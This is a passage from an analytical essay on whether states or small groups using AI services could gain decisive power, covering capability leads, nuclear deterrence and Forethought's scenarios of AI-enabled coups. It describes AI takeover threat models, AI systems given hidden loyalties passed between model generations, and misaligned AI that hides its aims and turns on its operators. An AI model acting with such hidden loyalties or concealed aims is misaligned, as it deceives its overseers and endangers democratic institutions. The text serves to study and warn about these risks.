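Philosophers have asked similar questions about institutions that contain no AI. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on the theory from his and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) and gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals. It must also be able to act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

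List argues that some organised groups meet these conditions. If we cannot explain how a group behaves without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. Economists explain firms this way, and scholars of international relations often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two strategic players. The people who happen to be walking down a street are not an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. Workers who strike together may share an intention, but the agents are still the individual workers.

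A group can count as one agent even if its members disagree deeply or struggle with one another for power, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. So competition between Drexler's AI services would not prevent a state that used them from counting as one agent.

The state with services meets List's conditions for being an agent. Its intelligence reports serve as beliefs, its budgets and orders record its goals, and its ministries can act on both. The worldwide market for AI services would probably not meet these conditions, because millions of customers would use the services for unrelated purposes and no single set of goals would explain the combined result.

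The state is one agent, as the objection says, but it was already one before it had any AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were agents throughout the Cold War, and neither dominated the world. Being an agent lets a state want dominance and pursue it, but does not give it the necessary lead over its rivals.

What the agent is made of also matters, because it affects whether people can change its goals. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. A state's goals depend on what its members believe, want and do, so an election or a mass resignation can change them, whereas no vote could change the goals of a single AI system that had taken control.

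### When a person supplies the strategy

In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It understands its situation, plans strategically, and decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

In a modified version, the AI is just as good at production but has no strategic plans and little understanding of its situation. A person seeking power provides the plans and the understanding. They break the plan into steps the AI can carry out, guide the AI when a decision needs strategic judgement, hide the operation from anyone who might interfere, and expand it as their power grows. Everyone else may permanently lose control of the future.

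The AI system in this version of the disaster needs only the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability. If AI systems become highly capable before they can reliably plan for themselves, this version could happen sooner than the original.

An obvious response is that the person and the machine together have all three properties, so the example confirms the classic argument. Even if we accept this, the two cases differ in three practical ways.

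The first difference is in how each can be prevented. Governments can try to stop human misuse with laws, police, controls on access and international agreements. Preventing an AI system from developing dangerous goals is a technical problem, which arresting people does not solve. This difference matters most when the person in charge is a criminal or the head of a company. It matters less when a government directs the services, because that government also controls the police.

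A plan might also be easier to detect when people direct the machines than when it exists only inside a neural network. People have to give instructions, move money and exchange messages, and investigators can look for all of these. But states are experienced at keeping such activity secret. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the operation in secret.

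The last difference is scalability. A person can direct only a limited number of systems at once, while AI systems that direct themselves do not have to wait for human attention. Of the three differences, only this one limits how much power the human and the machines could have together. The other two affect whether somebody else could stop them.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith has since distinguished four ways in which AI agents could have a decisive strategic advantage, by which he roughly means the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The right-hand column extends his idea to states and other groups that use AI services, which requires changing "all humans" to "everyone else".

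| Type | For AI agents | Extended to human-directed systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | A single AI agent could seize control by itself, with no help from any other AI. | One state and its services could dominate the world without help from any other state. |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over if they coordinated, and they would be able to coordinate if they tried. | Several states could dominate the rest together, and would be able to coordinate. |
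| Short-term correlation | If a set of AI agents all sought power in problematic ways within a relatively short period, almost all humans would be disempowered, even if the agents did not coordinate. | Several governments or firms seize power during the same crisis, each for itself, and almost everyone else loses theirs. |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they sought power over a relatively long period. | Many governments or firms take a little more power every year, until almost everyone else has none. |

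How we classify a case depends partly on what we count as one agent. A state has a unilateral advantage if we count the whole state as one agent, but a coordination advantage if we count each ministry and company as a separate agent. Either way, the state has the same power, and its parts have to work to the same plan. The intelligence service has to tell the planners what it knows, and the factories have to build what the designers specify.

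The correlation cases are different because they require no coordination. Humanity could lose control to several actors who were fighting one another throughout. That would be a catastrophe, but none of them would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because none would dominate the others.

To dominate, an actor must be able to coordinate its capabilities. A single AI system with its own goals might do this, and so might a government cabinet directing hundreds of AI services that have no goals beyond their tasks. Whether the cabinet can keep the services working towards the same end matters more than whether we call the cabinet and its services one agent.

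### Is there enough human attention?

As a rough illustration, a leader who works 2,000 hours a year and spends half an hour on each decision has time for 4,000 decisions a year. If the services needed human judgement on a million decisions a year, the leader could make 0.4 per cent of them.

But 250 people working at the same rate could make all of these decisions, and governments employ far more officials than that. The true number would be higher because the officials would need time to coordinate, but a state could probably supply enough people. One person or a small group would have to either bring in more people, who might refuse or tell others, or leave more of the decisions to machines.

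The leader could leave routine decisions to a system that predicts what they would approve. Drexler proposes predictive models of human approval as a safety measure, and the third module in Carlsmith's company does a similar job. In the same example, such a model might approve 998,000 of the million decisions and send the other 2,000 to the leader, who could then direct the whole project in 1,000 hours, or half a working year. But if the model were wrong about one in every thousand decisions it approved, about 1,000 decisions that the leader would have rejected would go ahead each year. Most of these might be trivial, but one might be an attack on another country's power grid.

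Hiring more officials does not solve the separate problem of speed. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops, so their oversight need not slow the research down. He distinguishes this from uses of AI that act on the world. A cabinet that needs six hours to meet can easily oversee a six-year sensor project, but it cannot decide how to respond to a cyberattack that is over in ten minutes. For such an attack, it would have to write rules in advance and let its services apply them.

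A state's leaders therefore have enough attention to direct a long campaign in research, production and diplomacy, where the important choices are few and there is time to make them. In a fast conflict, the cabinet could still choose the aim and write the rules, but the services would have to assess the situation, choose a response and carry it out before any minister knew about it. A collection of services that can do this is a strategic planner of the kind Carlsmith describes.

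## Can any one actor get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive?

A cabinet that can keep its AI services working towards one end still has rivals, and they can buy or build services too. To dominate them, it would have to get far ahead in AI and then turn that lead into power over other states. These are separate steps, though people often discuss them as one. A country might have by far the best AI in the world and still be unable to stop a rival's nuclear missiles. Or it might have a good plan for disarming its rivals but never get more than a few weeks ahead of them in AI.

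### The "brain in a box"

In the classic argument, the large lead comes from a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, at first found this argument convincing but came to doubt parts of it, as he explained to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He called the scenario behind it "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the argument alongside Bostrom. In this scenario, AI systems stay narrow for years and change the world very little. Then, within a month or even a day, someone has a single system about as capable as a person in almost every respect. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote a good deal about what such a system might do next, but Garfinkel thinks people often take its sudden arrival for granted.

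He considers a smoother path more likely. Every year AI systems can do a few more human tasks, individual systems become more general, and they work for longer without help. The first system that can do everything a person can may already be far better than people at most things, and it may appear in a world full of other highly capable systems. Research would also be automated gradually, with no particular year in which science switches from manual to automatic. The staff of a chip company such as Intel or Nvidia do many different jobs, including designing circuits, planning factories and choosing suppliers, and AI would take over some of these jobs each year.

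Lempel asked about the moment when one system can contribute more to AI progress than all the world's other AI systems together. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might extend its lead. But he replied that for one system to be that far ahead, a large jump must already have happened, so the feedback loop cannot explain the jump. He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic argument at below 10 per cent, which he called "a somewhat made up number". Evidence from evolution would be most likely to raise his estimate. Relatively few generations and mutations separate humans, who have been to the Moon, from ancestors who made only crude tools. Garfinkel would want someone to show that AI development resembles human evolution closely enough to expect a similar jump.

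The research group AI Impacts reached a similar view from the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are unconvincing, though not decisively so. It adds that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires an advance that large.

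That last claim is more doubtful when an organisation holds the lead. Garfinkel's argument is about single systems, but a state with hundreds of services could pull ahead through many small improvements. Smooth progress would mostly remove the surprise, since rivals could see the state pulling ahead and would have some time to copy or obstruct it.

### Individual intelligence and the power of societies

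Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a system would gain much power just by being cleverer than any human. She compares a Stone Age genius, who spends all day getting a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from knowledge, equipment and ways of cooperating that millions of other people built up. The Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one research project, but Grace sees no reason to expect it to outdo the whole of society.

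This is a good objection to the claim that a lone AI starting in a laboratory could gain a decisive lead, but it is weaker when applied to a state, because a state's AI services would add to what its society can already do.

How much AI systems added to a state's power would depend partly on how many it could run. Grace thinks AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She also points out that feedback loops can be slow. Technology has been helping people improve technology for centuries, so anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs evidence that the feedback loop in AI development is fast.

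Grace also argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have equally good tools. An agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who had an image generator. She expects agents to do better at quick, repeated tasks, where handing work back and forth wastes time, but to have only a small advantage in large, slow projects such as advanced science. If she is right, a country that built a unified agent would not automatically get far ahead of one that relied on services.

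In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), the economist Robin Hanson approached the question through the size of firms. He had already argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single advance is seldom big enough to put one small team ahead of everyone else. He reads Drexler's report as making a similar claim about tasks, that people can divide them among many narrow services from separate suppliers. Drexler's critics reply that one large system will do a wide range of tasks more efficiently than many small ones. Rohin Shah, for example, expects a single agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone can build it, because systems trained as a whole have repeatedly beaten systems that people assembled from parts.

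Hanson compares this to Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would end up with one monopolist. Economists have since studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. A firm does better to make something itself when it must coordinate that thing closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify it in a contract. Otherwise buying is usually cheaper, so most scholars don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge.

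The comparison supports Drexler's account of how a market would organise AI work. It is less informative about a government that wants to win, because a government can keep work in-house for secrecy even when buying would be cheaper. A leader's advantage also depends on more than efficiency, and Drexler himself expected automation to favour organisations with private tools and large resources.

### Could a project win without a jump?

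Kokotajlo accepted smooth progress for the sake of argument and asked whether one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90 per cent of the time. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to one of 30 years, and technology projects often have leads of that size.

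A project would hoard its discoveries to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones. The project with the most private ideas therefore has the most ideas overall, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. Secrets leak, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition of rivals could easily pool its AI research, and if one did, he would count the coalition as a project that might win. He concluded that a future like the one Christiano describes had at least a 30 per cent chance of producing a single project able to take over.

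He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader is 60 ideas ahead and its rival gains 20 ideas a year, so the rival needs three years to catch up. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, mostly because of public discoveries, the rival gains 200 ideas a year, and the same 60 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

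At the slower pace, a 30-year lead would have been 600 ideas. At the faster pace, a lead of only three years is needed, but that is also 600 ideas. A leader who is 60 ideas ahead is therefore no closer to dominance than before. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century. In a reply to a comment, he wrote that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least when many groups contribute to progress. The argument he first gave for his 30 per cent estimate therefore no longer supports it.

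His correction leaves an important exception. If every project keeps all its work to itself and speeds up by using its own tools, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, but its lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate. He still thinks a single company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to win.

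### What a lead is worth

Suppose the amount of some capability doubles at regular intervals, and a follower repeats the leader's progress after a delay. The leader's advantage is then

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

with both times in months. A four-month lead at a four-month doubling time gives a ratio of 2, because the leader has had time for one more doubling. The table gives the ratio for several leads.

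| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | 16,384 |

People who agree about today's leads can disagree about whether a lead could be decisive if they expect different rates of progress. A four-month lead is a modest advantage at the table's slower rates but an enormous one if capability doubles every month.

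But Kokotajlo's correction applies here. If a leader is twice as capable as its rival and both speed up together because they share most of their discoveries, the leader remains twice as capable, so once the doubling time falls to one month, the rival is only one month behind. To become 16 times as capable as its rival, the leader must keep its whole four-month head start while its own progress accelerates, so the rival cannot share in the acceleration until four months later.

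The ratio measures a stylised capability, such as how much software a project can write in a day, rather than power. A state with 16 times as much of this capability does not have 16 times as many ships, and its chance of winning a war might rise by a lot or hardly at all. A ratio above 1 is also not enough for a superpower in Bostrom's sense. A state with twice the capability of each of three equal rivals would still have less than the three combined, 2 units against 3. With 16 times as much, it would have 16 units against 3.

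### How large are today's leads?

No AI developer has recently stayed visibly ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines language models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A model can lose first place to a newer model from the same company, so a company's lead may last longer than a single model's.

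The margins are also small. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra did better on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. By November, newer versions of both models held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch also gave them real tasks from its own work, and neither met its standard for an employee.

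For dominance between states, the gap between countries matters more than the gap between companies. The gap between the leader and open-weight models is also useful to measure. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. A leader therefore cannot be further ahead of its rivals than it is ahead of these models, provided the rivals have the computers to run them.

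| Who is behind | Measure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models, behind US models | Epoch's general index, 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | UK government cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

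Epoch AI found that US developers had made every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, which would make the frontier models 3.4 times as capable if capability doubles every four months. Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models lagged by about four months, or 8 points, on the same index.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the government tests, which measure the lag in one area, cyber. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer simulated attacks. One attack has 32 steps through a company's network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it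 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other capability from these tests.

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cyber capability has narrowed, but the newer figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does not confirm this. Epoch found GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their figures may not reflect a real change.

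These measurements cover only models that developers have released or let others test, so they would miss a lead that a developer kept hidden. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and stop sharing their best work. The one-month column of the earlier table is hypothetical. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month in 2026, but a researcher can run twice as many agents without getting twice as much done.

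Measuring a lead in time can also understate the advantage, because two countries with equally good models may be able to run very different numbers of copies. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, so the American site could do about 14 times as much work with the same model. These figures are for single sites, not national totals. Rivals can also evade limits on their hardware, and Epoch has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

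The public figures do not show any actor with a decisive lead, or close to one. The gap between countries is larger and has lasted longer than the gap between the top companies. It would matter much more if progress became both very fast and very private.

### Nuclear deterrence

An actor with a large lead in AI would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Most of Kokotajlo's historical examples predate 1945, so they fit this case badly. A state with 1939 weapons could have destroyed the armies of 1910 without much fear for its own cities. The forces of 1990 would probably have won most battles against those of 1960, but the 1960 forces had thermonuclear bombs. A weaker country with such bombs could do so much damage that defeating it would not be worthwhile.

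In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered how AI might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. They think each would be very hard even with advanced AI, partly because the defender can adapt, and they expect deterrence to survive. But Shulman thought that a technological gap of many generations might let the leading power safely disarm its rivals.

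A simplified calculation shows how both could be right about leads of different sizes. Suppose a rival keeps 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker with no AI advantage would have a 5 per cent chance of missing each one. Suppose also that the chance of a miss falls in proportion to the attacker's lead, so an attacker with twice the capability misses half as often. This second assumption favours the attacker, since better analysis cannot find a submarine whose sound never reaches a sensor.

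| Capability ratio | Chance of missing each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.31% | 0.31 | 73% |

With twice the rival's capability, the attacker would almost certainly lose at least one city. With 16 times as much, its chance of being hit would be about one in four. Also having missile defences that stopped nine in ten of the surviving weapons would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. A large enough lead in several areas at once could therefore greatly weaken deterrence. The defender could respond by keeping more weapons. With 400 in separate places instead of 100, the chance that none survived the first strike would fall from 73 per cent to about 29 per cent.

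The calculation assumes that misses are independent. If they are not, the attacker's real chance of success could be higher or lower than calculated. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable every weapon together, or a single wrong assumption about how submarines behave might leave a whole fleet untouched. The attacker could not find out which by rehearsing, so its leaders would be risking their cities on an untested estimate. A cautious government would probably not attack, but one that expected its rival to attack next year might.

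### From designs to weapons

The closest historical case to a decisive lead is the American nuclear monopoly. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had the world's largest economy. It still did not dominate the Soviet Union, because it had few bombs in the first years, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and American leaders were unwilling to start another world war to stop other countries from building the bomb.

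Factories would limit an AI leader in a similar way. Suppose a weapons programme needs two years of design and four years of building and testing. If AI makes the design work 16 times as fast, it takes about six weeks, but the whole programme still takes just over four years, which is about 1.5 times as fast as before. If AI also doubled the speed of building and testing, the programme would take a little over two years, or 2.8 times as fast. For a larger gain, the state would need better designs and also better robots, mines and power stations, most of which its rivals could photograph from space.

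*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability, which is what AI systems can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People and institutions decide how to use new capabilities, and institutions usually change slowly. Grace likewise argues that money, allies and legal rights can matter as much as intelligence. A government already has all three, but it has to retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures to use AI, and a smaller rival that adopts AI faster could reduce its lead.

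Cyberattacks are made of software and need no factories, so a state far ahead in hacking could use its lead almost at once. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, included the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" in their 2025 list of national security problems that very advanced AI might cause. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* mentions drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyber weapons and weapons that nobody has yet thought of as candidates, but only the cyber weapons would need no factories.

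The evidence so far shows that AI models can have strong cyber capabilities without correspondingly large effects. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixed versions, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. It did this for six releases. Yet in polls by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, US adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September than in June, when Claude Fable 5 launched. The polls would not have detected one government spying on another, and three months is a short time. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into an actively defended network.

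Mitre and Predd list a gradual shift in the balance of power as a separate problem from the wonder weapon. Over years, a country could use AI to grow its economy, improve its army and attract allies without inventing a decisive weapon. This route is slower and more visible, but it does not depend on a single strike that nobody can rehearse. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI could do most work, the amount of AI a country could run would largely determine its economic power, as the size and skill of its workforce do now.

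### What rivals would do in the meantime

Rivals would probably try to stop a leader while it was building factories or preparing an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which saw another heading for dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threatened state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

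The threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice the project in time and can damage it. Huge data centres are easy to find and hard to move, which makes sabotage easier, but fast progress leaves rivals less time to act. If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is twice as capable as its rivals and somehow stops them from progressing needs a year to become 16 times as capable as they are. If it doubles every month, the leader needs three months, and a rival government may take longer than that to agree on what its spies have found. A leader that expected sabotage would also have good reasons to spread its computers out, bury them or keep quiet about its progress, which would make it harder for rivals to be sure they still had time to act.

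Christiano thought a corporation was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, but he was less confident about large states. In a comment Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government instead of fighting it.

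A leader could also gain a great deal of power without reaching Bostrom's standard. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state with a large lead in cyber operations, drones and intelligence might coerce most of the countries without them long before it could safely threaten a nuclear power. It would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because a few rivals could destroy its cities. That limit on its power might make little difference to a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

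## How could a small group use obedient AI systems to seize power at home?

To take over its own country, a group needs control of the government and enough obedience from soldiers and officials to keep it. It does not have to outmatch any other state. The cabinet that ran the submarine project was a lawful government, but a president who ignores an election result could use the same AI services, and so could the head of the company that supplies them. If the country led the world in AI, whoever seized power there would take over that lead too.

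### Why plotters have needed other people

Early in 1920 the German government ordered a naval brigade of several thousand men to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the brigade into Berlin instead, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor. Most of the army's leaders would not let their troops fire on the brigade, so the ministers fled. But hardly anyone would work for Kapp. Ministry officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused to release money to him, and a general strike left Berlin without trams, gas or electricity. He gave up after four days.

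The generals' refusal let Kapp into the capital, but clerks and workers then forced him out by refusing to work. Refusal therefore does not always protect a lawful government, but nobody can rule for long if too many people stop work.

Plotters also risk exposure before they act, because anyone they ask for help might refuse and warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or talking. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^200, or about 2 per cent. With 20 people it is 67 per cent, and with five it is 90 per cent. Real people's decisions are not independent, since they watch one another. One officer's refusal encourages others to refuse, while a coup that looks certain to succeed attracts people who would have preferred to stay out.

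### What changes when AI does the work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take power without this cooperation, including in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Some of their scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. They wrote that all of this was well beyond the systems of the time.

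The AI needs no goals of its own, because a service that drafts orders or approves payments does so for whoever has the authority to give it tasks. If such services had staffed the German ministries and the central bank in 1920, Kapp would have needed only the authority to give them tasks, unless someone had built in a check on whether he was entitled to it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to dictatorships in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocrat who used AI instead would not face those limits.

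AI workers would also tend to obey or refuse together. If a minister gives an illegal order to 10,000 officials, some will refuse, but 10,000 copies of one model will probably nearly all respond in the same way. If the developer could reliably train the model to refuse illegal orders, the copies would be a stronger check than the officials were, but they would be no check if the training missed that kind of order.

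### Loyalty to the person at the top

The simplest danger that Forethought describes involves no secrecy. Institutions replace staff with AI systems, and the systems put the leader's instructions first. The study imagines this in three places:

- A company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some employees want ethical limits too, but managers say these would slow the work down. The AI will now carry out instructions that are legal but could prepare the way for a coup.
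- An army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. They must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first.
- A popular president fills the civil service with AI that follows presidential directives and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

None of these leaders has to be planning a coup at the time. Leaders want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and in an emergency people ask fewer questions.

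It is also hard to say what the systems should do instead. A head of state does have legitimate authority over the army, so a robot that ignored every order it found doubtful would be dangerous in another way. Suppose the president and the supreme court disagree about whether an order is legal. The robot could follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, but this would give those people a great deal of hidden power. It could defer to a committee, but the committee could stage a coup. Or it could interpret the written rules for itself, but someone might find a loophole. Davidson and his co-authors do not choose between these options, but they recommend testing both the rules and the AI on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

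A plotter would have to trust the AI systems, and many people doubt that this would be wise. Amodei has argued that today's best AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that if a plotter depends on AI and has few people left to control it, a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could very easily take power for itself.

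Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. But plotters might not notice if the AI hid its aims, and the coup could succeed for a while before the AI turned on the coup's leader. Human accomplices are unreliable too, yet military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Unreliable AI is the biggest obstacle to a plan in which everything must work on a single day, but it matters less to a president who replaces officials over several years and can correct mistakes along the way.

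### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at a leading AI company, and describes how a hidden loyalty could spread:

1. The executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey the executive.
2. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
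3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it.
4. Governments and armies buy the later systems, or use them to design weapons.

By the time a military inspector examines the product, the tampering may be several generations old. The inspector may also have to rely on weaker AI than the company has, or may not be allowed to see how the company trained its systems.

Building a secret loyalty into an AI system would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to conceal what they will do later, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and inserting a loyalty takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Detection methods should also improve. The danger grows once AI does most of the research, because fewer colleagues are left to notice.

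A system with a sophisticated hidden loyalty would be much like the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario, which pretends to be friendly until it can act. The system would need a purpose that lasted from one task to the next, so it would no longer be a tool in the sense used here. But its purpose would come from a person, and a person would gain power rather than the AI.

### Exclusive access

Even if no army used AI weapons, a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to fall as costs rise and automated research lets the leader pull ahead, and perhaps also as governments merge projects for security. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions.

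Access could narrow inside each company too. Employees currently use powerful models with few restrictions because they need them for research. If AI takes over the research, the company can restrict the models to a handful of executives, who may also be able to hide how capable the models are. By one estimate, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This is speculative, but even with one ten-thousandth of that labor, the executives would direct the equivalent of at least 500,000 workers.

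Other institutions would have their own AI, which should help them resist. The authors agree that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. The top models now overtake one another every few weeks, so no company seems to have the kind of advantage the authors fear. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a gap of months would matter much more if progress sped up.

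Equal access also protects people only if they can act on what the AI tells them. A parliament might have an AI lawyer that proved the president's orders were illegal, but that would not stop robots that obeyed only the president. A leader with a loyal army of robots would not need better AI than everyone else. The parliament's AI would be more useful earlier, when parliament could use it to check who would control the robots under the contract.

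Companies already decide who can use their most capable models. If one of them let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its latest model, this would keep those abilities away from criminals, but the company would also choose who had them. Forethought recommends giving such capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, while several independent parties monitor their use. A small group of testers could fit that advice if some outsiders could also see how the company's own executives used the model.

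### From loyal systems to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI and two that do not require it. The examples are hypothetical.

| Route | What has to be in place | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed command structure | Autonomous weapons that put one leader's orders first | A head of state orders the weapons to support a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Military AI that its developer has tampered with | The head of a national AI project uses combat robots to depose the president |
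| Hacking | Military robots with shared weaknesses, and a few people with far better cyber capabilities | A president takes control of the robots after the legislature opposes him |
| Secret build-up | AI that can design and make weapons with almost no human help | A company threatened with a break-up builds its own drone force |
| Executive coup | A leader with exclusive access to superhuman political and legal advice | The leader wins landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively and dissolves the legislature |
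| Military coup | Armed forces that mostly rely on one AI adviser | Officers make the adviser tell everyone that the coup has already won |

The first four routes are difficult because most of the world's physical force still consists of people. The need for factories would also slow a secret build-up. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they say engineers still have a lot to do before robots can match people at every task.

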